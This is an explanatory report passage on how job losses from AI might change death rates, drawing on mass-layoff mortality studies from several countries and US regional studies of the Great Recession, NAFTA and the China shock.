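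These are the losses before anyone reacts to them. Families who lose income buy less from their neighbors, so the final loss would probably be larger.

### Why the same loss does more harm in some countries

Debt payments are one reason the same loss of revenue forces deeper spending cuts in some countries than in others. Imagine two governments that each lose revenue worth 1 percent of GDP and cannot borrow to replace it. The first collects 30 percent of GDP and pays 3 percent to its creditors, so it has to cut its other spending by 3.7 percent. The second collects 15 percent and pays 6 percent, so it has to cut its other spending by 11 percent. Revenue left after debt service is therefore a more useful measure than the more commonly quoted debt-to-GDP ratio, which would not show this difference.

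When a country earns less abroad, its currency tends to weaken, which makes imported food more expensive. Suppose import prices rise by 10 percent. A household that spends half its income on food, half of which is imported, loses 2.5 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 0.5 percent for a household that spends a fifth of its income on food, a quarter of which is imported. Families who receive money from relatives abroad have some protection, since each dollar buys more local currency.

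Informal work makes the damage harder to see. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and almost 90 percent work in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the World Bank. A laid-off clerk there can rarely afford to stay unemployed. She might start selling snacks, taking customers from existing sellers. The employment-to-population ratio stays the same even though she and the other sellers earn less, so a forecaster needs data on household income or spending.

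If a social protection benefit replaces 40 percent of each recipient's lost wage but reaches only one displaced worker in ten, it replaces 4 percent of lost wages overall. Social insurance coverage is generally low in developing countries, and cash-transfer programs often rely on lists of long-term poor households, which would leave out a call-center worker who had a decent salary until last month. Using AI to identify recipients has not yet solved this problem. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

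A forecaster should record these weaknesses separately from the size of the shock. Malawi has few call centers to lose, but a small cut in aid could do more harm there than a larger loss of exports would in the Philippines.

### Gains to subtract

The World Bank is optimistic about AI in poorer countries, where it estimates that AI could make workers more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs, or 3.6 jobs for every one at risk. In high-income countries the share is 18.7 percent, but that is only 1.3 jobs for every one at risk. Poorer countries also have more to gain from cheap expertise because they have few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers. A nurse there who screens patients with AI may not be replacing anyone, because there was no specialist to do the screening.

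Some of the evidence comes from AI tools already in use. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging raised the number of patients screened daily for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 percent. In a randomized trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to a chatbot for new and expectant mothers learned more and sought care more often. A text-message mathematics tutor gave students in Ghana nearly a year of extra learning for about $5 each. Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana changed their plans in response to AI weather forecasts, and some saved as much as $560.

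Firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand told the World Bank that AI would most likely raise their output by 11 percent in three years with the same staff, and few expected to employ fewer people. Developing countries also supply about a third of the world's exports of goods used to build and run AI. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing economies' potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year during the 2020s. Four years of that extra growth would make an economy about 3 percent larger than it would otherwise be, which is more than any loss in the table except Kenya's.

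If gains of that size reached fragile economies, AI could well save lives overall, but this is less likely in the next few years than the average suggests. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand lead the hardware exports, and none is among the world's most fragile economies. In April 2025, only 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, against nearly 25 percent in high-income ones. An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped owners who were already doing well but made weaker businesses perform worse, because their owners tended to follow generic advice that did not suit them. The health benefits are also mostly unproven. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

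A forecast of how AI as a whole will affect deaths should subtract every life that AI saves, but a forecast of the effect of job losses should subtract only the gains that come with those losses, such as lower prices from automated services. Better screening in Bangladesh doesn't depend on a bank in Ohio closing its call center in Manila, so it belongs in the baseline for the second forecast. Suppose that lost income causes 4,000 deaths in a country, cheaper services prevent 500 and better health care prevents 2,000. The toll of the job losses is 3,500, and the net toll of AI is 1,500. A forecaster should publish all three components, because the people who benefit from better screening may not be the ones whose families lost a wage.

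## What losing a job does to the health of workers and their families

The figure of 4,000 deaths from lost income in that example is invented. A real estimate has to start with people who lost their jobs, but simply comparing the unemployed with the employed would exaggerate the harm. People who drink heavily or have heart failure are more likely to lose a job and also more likely to die, so some deaths among the unemployed would have happened anyway.

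### The mass-layoff design

Economists avoid much of this problem by studying employers that closed a plant or cut a large share of their staff at once. When a steel mill closes for lack of orders, healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. Researchers can compare them with people of the same age, sex, pay and industry whose employers did not shrink. Any later gap in death rates probably comes from the job loss.

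In *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) applied this design to men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 while his employer was cutting at least 30 percent of its workforce, and they searched Social Security records for deaths up to 2002. They adjusted for each man's earlier pay and how much it had varied, because firms may have dismissed their least productive workers first, and some of those workers may already have been ill.

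A firm that keeps part of its staff can still single out sick workers for dismissal in ways that pay records don't reveal. As a check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with similar workers elsewhere. Suppose a firm dismisses 40 percent of its staff, and the death rate of the whole original staff is then 6 percent above normal. If the workers who stayed were unharmed, the increase among those who left is 6 / 0.4, or 15 percent. The firm's choice of whom to dismiss can't distort this figure, because sick workers are counted whether they leave or stay. The check gave results consistent with the main estimates.

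When a plant closes, the employer can't choose which workers to lay off. But plants that close tend to be small and pay less, so their workers may differ from the average worker in other ways.

### Death rates after a job loss

The published study, *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), found that death rates among these long-serving men were 50 to 100 percent higher in the year after displacement than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, the annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase were permanent, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The 2007 draft found little effect on men who lost their jobs close to retirement.

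The smaller, longer increase in mortality probably causes more deaths than the first-year spike. If a man's risk of dying in a given year is 3 in 1,000, doubling it for one year adds 3 deaths per 1,000 men. Raising it by 12 percent for twenty years adds about 7, or more, since the risk rises with age. The Danish plant-closure study cited by Chan and colleagues shows a similar pattern, with mortality 79 percent higher in the year of displacement and 11 percent higher after twenty years.

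The longest record comes from Finland, where Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, followed 590,823 private-sector workers from the recession of the early 1990s until 2020. In a 2024 preprint, Zellers and colleagues report that workers who had lost their jobs in a closure or mass layoff were 17 percent more likely to die in any given year up to 2000. Averaged over the whole period to 2020, the increase was 9 percent. That average includes the worse early years, so the increase in the last decade must have been smaller than 9 percent. The Pennsylvania estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 lost years assumes that the increase does not shrink over time, so it is probably too high for a country like Finland.

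The displaced workers had more deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence in every period that Zellers and colleagues examined. Deaths from cancer and heart disease rose only in the longer follow-ups, and the increase in lung cancer suggests that smoking was partly responsible. A five-year forecast should therefore include few, if any, extra cancer deaths.

Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs are not an entirely random group. When Zellers and colleagues adjusted for sex, education and family status, the increase up to 2000 fell from 26 percent to 17. Selection is a bigger problem in studies that count any kind of layoff. *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) found about 19 excess deaths per 10,000 people a year among Americans with one past layoff and 33 among those with two or more. A Finnish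 study of plant closures implies about 3.5 per 10,000 a year among displaced men. Yu and colleagues measured deaths at older ages, which explains some of the gap, but poor health before the layoffs may well explain some of it too.

The best evidence from a middle-income country comes from Brazil. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, studied workers who lost formal jobs between 2006 and 2014 at firms that dismissed more than a third of their staff in a year. They matched each displaced worker to a similar worker at a firm without mass layoffs. Displaced men were 33 percent more likely to go to the hospital in an emergency over the next four years. Their mortality was 54 percent higher in the first year and 23 percent higher on average over eight years.

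That is about 190 extra deaths per 100,000 displaced men over the eight years. The true number is probably nearer 300, because Amorim and colleagues could link only 64 percent of death records to a person. The missing records lower the count, but they should not change the 23 percent much if they are equally common in both groups. A forecaster should therefore apply this study's percentage to a national death rate.

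Even the percentage increase in deaths may not hold outside Brazil, because accidents, assaults and other external causes account for 62 percent of the extra deaths there. A country with few murders and safer roads would presumably see a smaller increase. Poorer countries without Brazil's free public hospitals might see a larger one.

The increase was also larger in China. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, studied 3,494 workers at state-owned enterprises during a wave of government-ordered layoffs. Those who lost their jobs were 50 percent more likely to die in a given year. The sample is small, so this figure deserves less weight than the Finnish or Brazilian ones.

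According to research summarized in *Are some populations resilient to recessions?*, a recession may lower mortality among people who keep their jobs, so none of these estimates measures the change in a whole country's death rate.

### Partners and children

A count of deaths among displaced workers alone misses a large part of the toll. Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2025), in *In Sickness and in Health*, found 1,100 additional deaths over twenty years for every 100,000 Finnish men who lost their jobs, and 40 percent of those deaths were among the men's partners. In a 2022 draft, Gathmann and colleagues put the number in the first five years at 240.

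The men were 20 to 49 years old, lived with a partner and worked at plants that closed between 1991 and 1993, when Finnish unemployment rose from 3.5 to more than 16 percent. Closures hit so many firms during that slump that the displaced men closely resembled the average worker, which helps the study.

Displaced men who died lost about 21 years of life on average. The roughly 690 extra deaths per 100,000 displaced men therefore amount to about 14,500 lost years, or about 0.15 years per displaced man. The draft gives 1,451 years per 1,000 men, which is ten times as much and appears to be an error. The Pennsylvania figure is far higher mainly because it covers the rest of each man's life, while most of the Finnish men were still under 65 when the count ended.

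Gathmann and colleagues looked for reasons why mortality rose among the partners of workers who lost their jobs. Grief after a husband's death explained little of the increase. Partners also did not take on much extra work that might have harmed their health, since their earnings rose by at most 3 percent. Women with dependent children at home showed no increase in mortality, and it is unclear why.

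When women lost their jobs, neither they nor their partners were more likely to die. Amorim and colleagues also found no significant effect on women's deaths or hospital admissions in Brazil, even though women lost a slightly larger share of their earnings than men did (39 percent versus 36 percent). Lost income alone therefore can't explain the harm to men. Zellers and colleagues did find an effect on women, though a smaller one than on men, so the effect on women may not be zero.

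In Brazil, children's hospital admissions for injuries and other external causes nearly tripled in the year after their father lost his job, from a low base of about 40 per 100,000. A mother's job loss had no such effect.

### Mental health and life satisfaction

Far more people become unhappy or depressed after losing a job than die of it. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded from studies in many countries that losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the loss of income would explain.

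Finding a new job may not undo the damage. A German study in the review found lower wellbeing at least five years after people returned to work, while a US study using the same methods cast doubt on any lasting effect. The evidence suggests the damage lasts longest in people who were unemployed when young. If the German result is right, a forecast that counts harm only until people find work will miss some of it.

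Jobs also provide status, a daily routine and a shared purpose. In an Australian survey of unemployed people, financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing, but losing these other benefits mattered too, so money alone would only partly help. Unemployed people can also become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same, which suggests that some of their distress came from failing to do what society expects.

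Norms about work may change if a great many people lose their jobs to AI. Chan and colleagues expect them to persist in the short run, especially if AI displaces some occupations and spares others, so studies of ordinary unemployment should be a reasonable guide to the first few years. They would be a poor guide to a society in which most people had chosen to stop working, because people generally do well when they retire voluntarily but not when they are forced to.

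### A minority takes most of the loss

An average loss of earnings can hide two very different groups of workers. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compared each displaced worker with a specially built comparison group and found that most recovered quickly, while a small number suffered catastrophic losses. The workers who recovered had switched industry, occupation or, above all, region soon after losing their jobs. Those with catastrophic losses made about as many switches, but later.

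Age, sex and education explained little of the difference, even among people who lost jobs at the same firm. A government would therefore find it hard to predict on the day of the layoff which workers will be harmed, but it could check six months later who still lacks steady work.

Deaths are probably concentrated in the same minority. Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose more among men who lost more earnings, and they estimated in their 2007 draft that lower average earnings could explain 50 to 75 percent of the long-term increase. Income had a smaller role in other studies. In Finland, the fall in family resources accounted for at most a quarter of the extra deaths among men. In Brazil, Amorim and colleagues found that the effect of job loss on men's admissions for illness varied little with the income loss predicted for them. But the effect on admissions for injuries was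 72 percent larger in the group with the largest predicted losses than in the group with the smallest.

If slow adjustment causes much of the harm, the number of extra deaths per displaced worker will depend on the speed of AI adoption. Suppose 10 of every 100 displaced workers adjust slowly in normal times, and nearly all the extra deaths occur among them. If a long queue for retraining raises that number to 20, extra deaths per displaced worker roughly double. Moving to another region also helps less when AI removes the same kind of job everywhere. An estimate from Finland or Pennsylvania could then be too low, even for workers who closely resemble those studied.

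### Unemployment insurance as a buffer

Amorim and colleagues used a Brazilian rule to test whether unemployment benefits protect health. A worker who has claimed unemployment insurance can claim again only if at least 16 months separate the two layoffs. Men laid off just after the 16-month mark are much like men laid off just before it, except that they qualify for three to five months of benefits worth about 80 percent of their old pay.

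For men aged 35 and older, qualifying reduced hospital admissions from external causes by 60 percent in the first year but had no effect on admissions for illness. Deaths from external causes fell by 24 percent among men of all ages, but that estimate is so imprecise that the drop could be due to chance.

The 60 percent figure is probably too high. Qualifying for benefits raised the share of men who received them by only 58 percentage points, so a 60 percent reduction would mean that benefits prevented practically every such admission among the men who received them because of the rule. Admissions of younger men rose slightly, though not significantly, leaving almost no change for all ages combined. Benefits probably do prevent some injuries among older men, but a forecaster shouldn't subtract 60 percent of the toll just because a country has unemployment insurance.

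Comparisons between countries also give mixed evidence on whether generous benefits reduce deaths after job loss. Finnish workers could draw benefits averaging 60 percent of their old pay for 23 months and kept their public health care. Gathmann and colleagues found that men's deaths rose less there in the early years than in Pennsylvania, where many workers probably lost health insurance with their jobs. In the long run, the increases were similar. Denmark also has a strong welfare state, but its first-year increase was as large as Pennsylvania's. Within the United States, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that the study linking automation to overdose and suicide deaths found suggestive evidence that generous unemployment insurance weakened the link.

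The timing of government benefits may matter as well as the amount. Research on Brazil summarized by the International Growth Centre found that displaced workers' spending closely follows the cash they have on hand. A worker who receives severance pay as a lump sum may therefore run short of money sooner than one who receives the same amount in monthly payments.

### Applying the estimates to office workers

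Most of the evidence comes from men, many of them in manufacturing, but AI threatens many clerical jobs held by women. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 office workers, 60,000 of them women. The Finnish figure would give 1,100 deaths over twenty years if applied to all of them, and 440 if applied only to the men. Even the lower number assumes that every man has a partner.

Job loss can raise mortality by a larger percentage among younger workers than among older ones. Among the Finnish workers, the increase was largest for those born between 1959 and 1969, the youngest group. In China it was largest for people who lost their jobs in their thirties. The Brazilian evidence is particularly useful here because, as Amorim and colleagues reported in 2025, the displaced workers were 30 years old on average and had been in their jobs for only 17 months. But young people have a low risk of death to begin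 with. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 at age 25 and 4 in 1,000 at age 50, a 17 percent increase means 17 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year at the younger age and 68 at the older.

The two best studies differ on whether the health effects of losing a job depend on education. In Finland, Zellers and colleagues found about the same percentage increase in deaths at every level of education. Amorim and colleagues found no significant rise in hospital admissions among college-educated men, and their estimated effect on deaths was below zero, even though these men lost a similar share of their income to less educated men. Only 7 percent of the displaced men in that study were college-educated, so the Finnish result seems somewhat more reliable. Graduates in Finland had a death rate about 30 percent lower than workers with only primary education, so the same percentage increase meant fewer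 additional deaths per 1,000 graduates.

These starting assumptions for a rich country are rough judgments based on the studies above. A forecaster should use wider ranges if AI closes off a whole occupation.

| Group | Assumption for the first ten years |
|---|---|
| Displaced men without a degree | Death rate 10 to 25 percent higher |
| Displaced men with a degree | Death rate 0 to 20 percent higher |
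| Displaced women | Death rate 0 to 10 percent higher |
| Partners of displaced men | Up to two extra deaths for every three among the men |
| People whom firms never hired | Few or no extra deaths, but lower earnings and life satisfaction |

The last row has the weakest evidence, because mass-layoff studies can't cover people who had no job to lose. These people could still make up much of the total, since the firms that adopted Copilot cut hiring while departures did not rise. In Fofanah's simulation, with an elasticity of demand of 2, AI reduced human employment by 12.2 workers, about 5 through openings that AI filled and about 7 through dismissals.

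Graduates who can't find work avoid the shock of dismissal, which probably causes many of the deaths in the first year after a job loss. But low income and a poor start to their careers could still harm their health more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave unemployed young American men work during the Great Depression. Participation added about a year to their lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent, though it had no effect on wages or employment in the short run. The men also grew taller, so better food may explain part of the benefit. If missing out on early work does comparable harm, most of the resulting deaths will come decades after the period a typical forecast covers.

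## Why some economic contractions raise death rates and others lower them

Workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff die at higher rates for years afterwards. But when many jobs disappear from a region of the United States, the region's overall death rate has risen in some cases and fallen in others. During and after the Great Recession of 2007–2009, death rates fell most in the places where unemployment rose most. After the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, death rates rose in the places whose factories faced the most new competition from Mexico. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo worked on studies of both episodes that used similar data and methods, so a difference in technique probably doesn't explain the contrast. A forecaster has to decide which of these contractions an AI shock would resemble, because the answer could determine whether to predict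 more deaths or fewer.

### Fewer deaths in the Great Recession

In *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (2025), Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues estimated that a rise in unemployment the size of the Great Recession's lowers the annual age-adjusted death rate by 2.3 percent for at least ten years. They compared commuting zones, groups of US counties that approximate local labor markets. Unemployment rose by 2.9 percentage points in the least affected quarter of zones and by 6.7 points in the most affected quarter. Each additional point was associated with a fall of about 0.5 percent in the death rate, so the average rise of 4.6 points corresponds to the 2.3 percent estimate.

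In a 2024 draft, Finkelstein and colleagues calculated that the Great Recession gave one in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life. Their estimates for 2010–2016 are much less precise than those for the recession itself, so the initial fall in mortality is more certain than its ten-year duration. Of more than 300 experts surveyed in 2023, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and only 27 percent predicted that it had lowered it.

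About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and older, few of whom had a job to lose. Nearly half of all the avoided deaths were from cardiovascular disease. The whole decline in deaths occurred among people with no more than a high school education.

Finkelstein and colleagues found little support for an older theory that death rates fall because people who lose work have more time to exercise and less money for cigarettes and alcohol. Death rates fell immediately, but giving up smoking takes years to prevent many deaths, and surveys showed no significant change in smoking, drinking or exercise. They also found no evidence that nursing homes in hard-hit places hired more or better staff.

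The evidence is stronger for cleaner air as an explanation for the avoided deaths. For each percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate, the concentration of fine particles, which enter the lungs and bloodstream, fell by about 1.7 percent. These particles harm the heart, and less educated people tend to breathe more of them, which fits the pattern of avoided deaths.

The share of the decline that came from cleaner air is much less certain. Multiplying the fall in pollution by earlier estimates of its effect on elderly people gives 17 to 35 percent of the decline, on the very strong assumption that a year of exposure does 365 times the harm of a day. Adjusting for each county's change in pollution gives about 20 percent. A third method, which uses the recession's severity in upwind counties to isolate pollution that came from elsewhere, suggests that cleaner air could explain the entire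 decline.

### More deaths after NAFTA

To study NAFTA, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, needed a measure of exposure that did not depend on what happened to a place afterwards. They adapted one from earlier research on the agreement's effects on employment and voting. For each local industry, the measure multiplies the industry's share of local jobs in 1980 by two figures from 1990, the US tariff on Mexican goods and Mexico's export strength. Export strength compares Mexico's share of world exports in that industry with its share of exports overall. A zone's exposure is the sum over its industries:

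exposure = Σ (share of local jobs) × (export strength) × (tariff)

Suppose a tenth of one town's workers sew clothes, for which Mexico's export strength is 2 and the tariff is 15 percent. Sewing adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.15, or 0.03, to the town's exposure. In another town, a tenth of workers make machine parts, for which the export strength is 0.5 and the tariff is 2 percent. Machine parts add 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.001, to that town's exposure. The two industries employ the same share of workers in their towns, but sewing adds 30 times as much exposure.

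Finkelstein and colleagues compared places with similar shares of manufacturing employment to avoid mistaking the long decline of American manufacturing for an effect of NAFTA. Exposed places already had higher death rates in 1993, but the gap was not growing. After 1994 it widened steadily as tariffs fell and factories shed workers. Over the next 15 years, death rates in the most exposed quarter of places averaged 1.9 percent higher than they would have been if those places had been only as exposed as the bottom quarter. Average exposure was about 0.35 times the difference in exposure between those two groups, so the average effect was a 0.68 percent increase in death rates.

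Those figures come from the February 2026 version. In the abstract of a later revision, Finkelstein and colleagues still report more deaths in exposed areas but no longer give the 0.68 percent estimate, so a forecaster should check the latest version before using that number.

Men who were 25 to 44 when NAFTA began had the largest percentage increase. Their death rate rose by 8.9 percent in the most exposed quarter relative to the least exposed. But because old people die at much higher rates, about half the additional deaths were among people already 65 or older. Three-quarters of those were women, mostly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who then lost their jobs. In US survey data, widows receive about twice as much from younger relatives as married women of the same age. If that explanation is right, the harm could be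 greater in countries where few old people have pensions.

A separate study, *The Silk Road of Ashes* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2026), supports the main result. It found that death rates at ages 25 to 55 rose by 2.1 percent in places with high exposure relative to places with low exposure. It lists lower health insurance coverage among the likely causes, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in the share of people with insurance. They did find that more people aged 45 to 64 joined Medicare, probably because they had qualified for disability benefits.

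Competition from China had a similar effect. Chinese exports to the United States grew rapidly from the 1990s, causing factory losses that economists call the China shock. Earlier research found more overdose deaths among working-age people in affected places, and higher mortality among young men relative to young women. Finkelstein and colleagues extended the analysis to people of all ages. When imports from China took one more percentage point of the market for a place's products, its death rate over ten years rose by about 2.5 percent.

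### Factory jobs and other jobs

Manufacturing accounted for 82 percent of the fall in employment caused by NAFTA and 91 percent of the fall caused by Chinese imports, but only 15 percent of the fall in the Great Recession. Finkelstein and colleagues propose that this difference explains why the trade shocks and the recession had opposite effects on mortality. They tested the idea by comparing places that lost mainly factory jobs during the recession with places that lost mainly jobs in construction, shops and services.

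When factory losses reduced a place's employment-to-population ratio by one percentage point, its death rate averaged 1.4 percent higher over 2007–2016. When losses in other sectors reduced the ratio by one point, the death rate averaged 1.1 percent lower. If manufacturing makes up a share s of the losses, the percentage change in mortality for each point is

1.4s − 1.1(1 − s) = 2.5s − 1.1.

The result is zero when s is 0.44. Below that share, job losses lower mortality, and above it they raise it.

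| Cause of the job losses | Manufacturing share | Formula's result | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 15 percent | −0.7 percent | −0.7 percent |
| Ordinary changes from year to year | 33 percent | −0.3 percent | −0.4 percent |
| NAFTA | 82 percent | +1.0 percent | +1.4 percent |
| Chinese imports | 91 percent | +1.2 percent | +1.5 percent |

The numbers in the formula come from the Great Recession, so the first row does not test it. The other three rows do, and the formula predicts the correct direction in each. Its results for the two trade shocks are somewhat low but well within the margin of error.

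The break-even share of 0.44 is an uncertain estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of factory losses runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 percent, which puts the break-even share anywhere from 0.65 down to 0.33, even if the estimated effect of other losses is exactly right. The share also changes over time. In 2007–2009, one point of factory losses raised mortality by only 0.4 percent, while one point of other losses lowered it by 0.7 percent. In 2010–2016, the increase was 1.8 percent and the decrease was 1.3 percent. A shock with half its losses in factories would therefore lower deaths slightly at first and raise them later, so a three-year forecast and a ten-year forecast could differ in sign.

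Nobody has established why factory job losses are more harmful, but workers' age and sex do not seem to be the explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues tested whether the reason is that factory losses fall mainly on men aged 25 to 44, whose health suffers most from losing work. They separated those men from other workers and found that, in both groups, factory job losses were associated with higher mortality and other job losses with lower mortality.

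Another possibility is that factory jobs are unusually good jobs. They tend to pay more, last longer and have stronger unions than the alternatives, so workers lose more when these jobs disappear. Factories may also support the towns around them. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compared 704 commuting zones and found fewer suicides where more people worked in manufacturing. The association was stronger among women than men, and strongest among women aged 65 and older, most of whom presumably did not work in a factory. Places with more factories may differ in other ways that protect people, so this is only weak evidence that factories benefit the wider community.

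### What the formula predicts for AI

Generative AI mainly threatens office work, so s is close to zero and the formula predicts fewer deaths. In the fast scenario, net employment falls by 5.4 percent. Since 59.3 percent of US adults work, that lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 3.2 points. The formula lowers mortality by 1.1 percent for each point, so mortality would fall by 3.5 percent. The United States has about 3 million deaths a year, so AI job losses would prevent more than 100,000 of them.

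Studies of displaced workers find that their risk of death rises, while the formula predicts fewer deaths when employment falls. Both could be right about the people they cover. In a hypothetical town with 80,000 adults and 900 deaths a year, AI eliminates 3,200 office jobs and three-quarters of the workers find new ones, so the employment ratio falls by one percentage point. If the displaced workers' annual risk of death rises by 10 percent, from 3.0 to 3.3 in 1,000, there is about one additional death a year among them. The formula predicts about ten fewer deaths in the whole town. Both can be true only if deaths among everyone else fall by about eleven.

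The favorable prediction therefore depends almost entirely on benefits to people who did not lose a job. In the Great Recession, those people seem to have benefited because factories, power plants and vehicles ran less. But an insurance company that replaces its claims clerks with software handles as many claims as before. The clerks no longer drive to work, which might prevent a few crashes, but motor vehicle deaths made up only about 7 percent of the deaths avoided in 2007–2009. Data centers also need electricity, which could make the air dirtier if it comes from coal or gas.

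Suppose cleaner air accounts for 35 percent of the benefit from losing jobs outside manufacturing, and AI layoffs don't make the air cleaner. The predicted fall in mortality then shrinks from 1.1 to 0.7 percent per point. If cleaner air accounts for all of the benefit, the predicted fall disappears. If AI layoffs reduce spending enough to cause a general slump, output would fall and some of the benefit would return.

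Pollution does not explain very well why death rates rose when factory jobs were lost but fell when other jobs were. Factories pollute more than offices, so closing them should clean the air more and prevent more deaths. The harm to factory towns may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner air. Finkelstein and colleagues found no evidence that NAFTA changed air pollution, but they had complete data for only 234 counties, home to 40 percent of the population. Until someone explains why job losses outside manufacturing lower mortality, it is hard to know how much of that effect would carry over to job losses caused by AI.

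The kind of job matters too. Most of the jobs lost outside manufacturing in the recession were not the ones that AI now threatens. Some of the hardest-hit places were in Florida, Arizona and Nevada, where a housing and construction boom had collapsed. A well-paid programmer or claims adjuster in a shrinking occupation may resemble a machinist more than a shop assistant, because the next job is likely to be much worse. If losing factory jobs raises mortality because those jobs were good and hard to replace, then s should measure the share of good jobs lost, whatever the sector. A forecaster who set s to 0.5 for that reason would get a small rise in mortality instead of a large fall.

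How long the job losses lasted could also explain the contrast, since NAFTA's effect on employment grew for 15 years. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton attribute rising deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide to disadvantages that build up over a long time, rather than to a sudden fall in income. In the Great Recession study, a one-point rise in unemployment went with 1.4 percent fewer such deaths in 2010–2016. But *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, a literature review, cites a study using 2006 data in which a 1 percent increase in county unemployment went with a 4.6 percent higher overdose death rate. That result is an association, and poor places may have both more unemployment and more overdose deaths for other reasons.

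Some evidence suggests that permanence is not the main explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues divided the places hit by the Great Recession into those whose economies recovered quickly and those whose economies recovered slowly. Larger initial shocks were associated with lower mortality in both groups. If long-lasting losses raised death rates, the slow-recovery group should have fared worse. But neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero, so permanence remains a serious possibility.

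### What robots add

Industrial robots are a useful comparison because they can replace workers without reducing output. *Death by Robots* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) links automation to overdoses and suicides. The study used differences in the spread of automation that local conditions did not cause, so that towns already struggling would not distort the result. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the growth of factory automation between 1993 and 2007 substantially raised death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54. Homicides and deaths from cardiovascular disease also increased.

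Cardiovascular deaths fell in the Great Recession but rose here, as one would expect if replacing people with machines brings the harm of job loss without the cleaner air of a recession. But most of the affected workers had factory jobs, and the formula would have predicted more deaths for that reason alone. The study cannot separate the two explanations. It also covers working-age people, while most of the deaths avoided in the recession were among the elderly.

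A good test would use a case in which a technology permanently removed office jobs while output kept growing. Without one, a forecaster can at least calculate how much the forecast changes with the choice of precedent. The figures below are for a one-percentage-point fall in the US employment-to-population ratio.

| Assumption about AI job losses | Change in mortality | Deaths a year, US |
|---|---|---|
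| They act like other losses outside manufacturing | −1.1 percent | 33,000 fewer |
| They harm only the displaced workers | +0.1 percent | 3,000 more |
| They act like factory losses | +1.4 percent | 42,000 more |

The middle row uses the numbers from the imaginary town and seems the most reasonable starting point for a rich country, because its assumptions are the easiest to defend. It leaves out harm to partners and parents, which would raise the total, and any benefit from less traffic, which would lower it. The outer rows are plausible enough that a forecast should not exclude either. A forecaster who believes AI will cause a deep recession should give more weight to the first row, and one who expects whole occupations to disappear from particular towns, to the last.

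None of these numbers should go into a forecast for a fragile economy. If foreign clients closed call centers in Manila, output there would fall, but call centers produce little pollution, so the air would hardly improve. The workers' families would also have less protection than Medicare and Social Security give an American family.

### People who move

Researchers usually calculate local death rates using deaths from one source and population from another. Between censuses, the population figure is an estimate. If it still includes people who have left a depressed town, the town's calculated death rate will be too low.

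Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 deaths a year, and 200 people leave but the population count still includes them. If they had the same risk of death as everyone else, the town records 98 deaths and its death rate appears to fall by 2 percent. That is four times the effect that Finkelstein and colleagues found for a one-point rise in unemployment. People who move for work tend to be young and healthy, so the real error would be smaller, but it could still make a contraction appear to lower death rates when it didn't.

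Medicare records can avoid this problem because they follow people aged 65 and older wherever they live. When Finkelstein and colleagues assigned people to their current address, mortality in 2007–2009 fell by 0.51 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. When they used each person's 2003 address to correct for moves, it fell by 0.37 percent. Migration might therefore account for about a quarter of the effect among the elderly, though the difference could be due to chance. Undercounting departures should also make deaths from every major cause appear to fall, but cancer deaths did not change.

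Unrecorded departures would have had the opposite effect on the NAFTA result, hiding some of the increase in mortality. Finkelstein and colleagues also found no net loss of population in exposed places. The death rate could still rise without anyone's health changing if healthy people left and equally many sick people stayed or arrived. The population figures divide people by age and sex but not by health, so they can't completely rule this out.

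Migration could be a bigger problem in studies of AI job losses in poorer countries. A call-center worker who loses her job in Manila may return to her parents' province, and a census could take years to record the move. Researchers should follow individual workers where possible, or at least include the places those workers are likely to move to.

### Why local results may not add up

Comparing places shows how much worse or better one did than another, but it cannot reveal an effect that all of them share, which economists call the missing intercept. For example, a recession might lower mortality by 0.5 percent for each point that unemployment rises, while a stock market crash raises it by 3 percent everywhere. Mortality would then rise by 1.5 percent in a town where unemployment rises by 3 points, and fall by 0.5 percent in a town where it rises by 7 points. Comparing the towns would correctly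 show that mortality is 0.5 percent lower for each additional point of unemployment. But a researcher who multiplied that figure by the national rise in unemployment would report that the recession saved lives, even if deaths rose in most towns.

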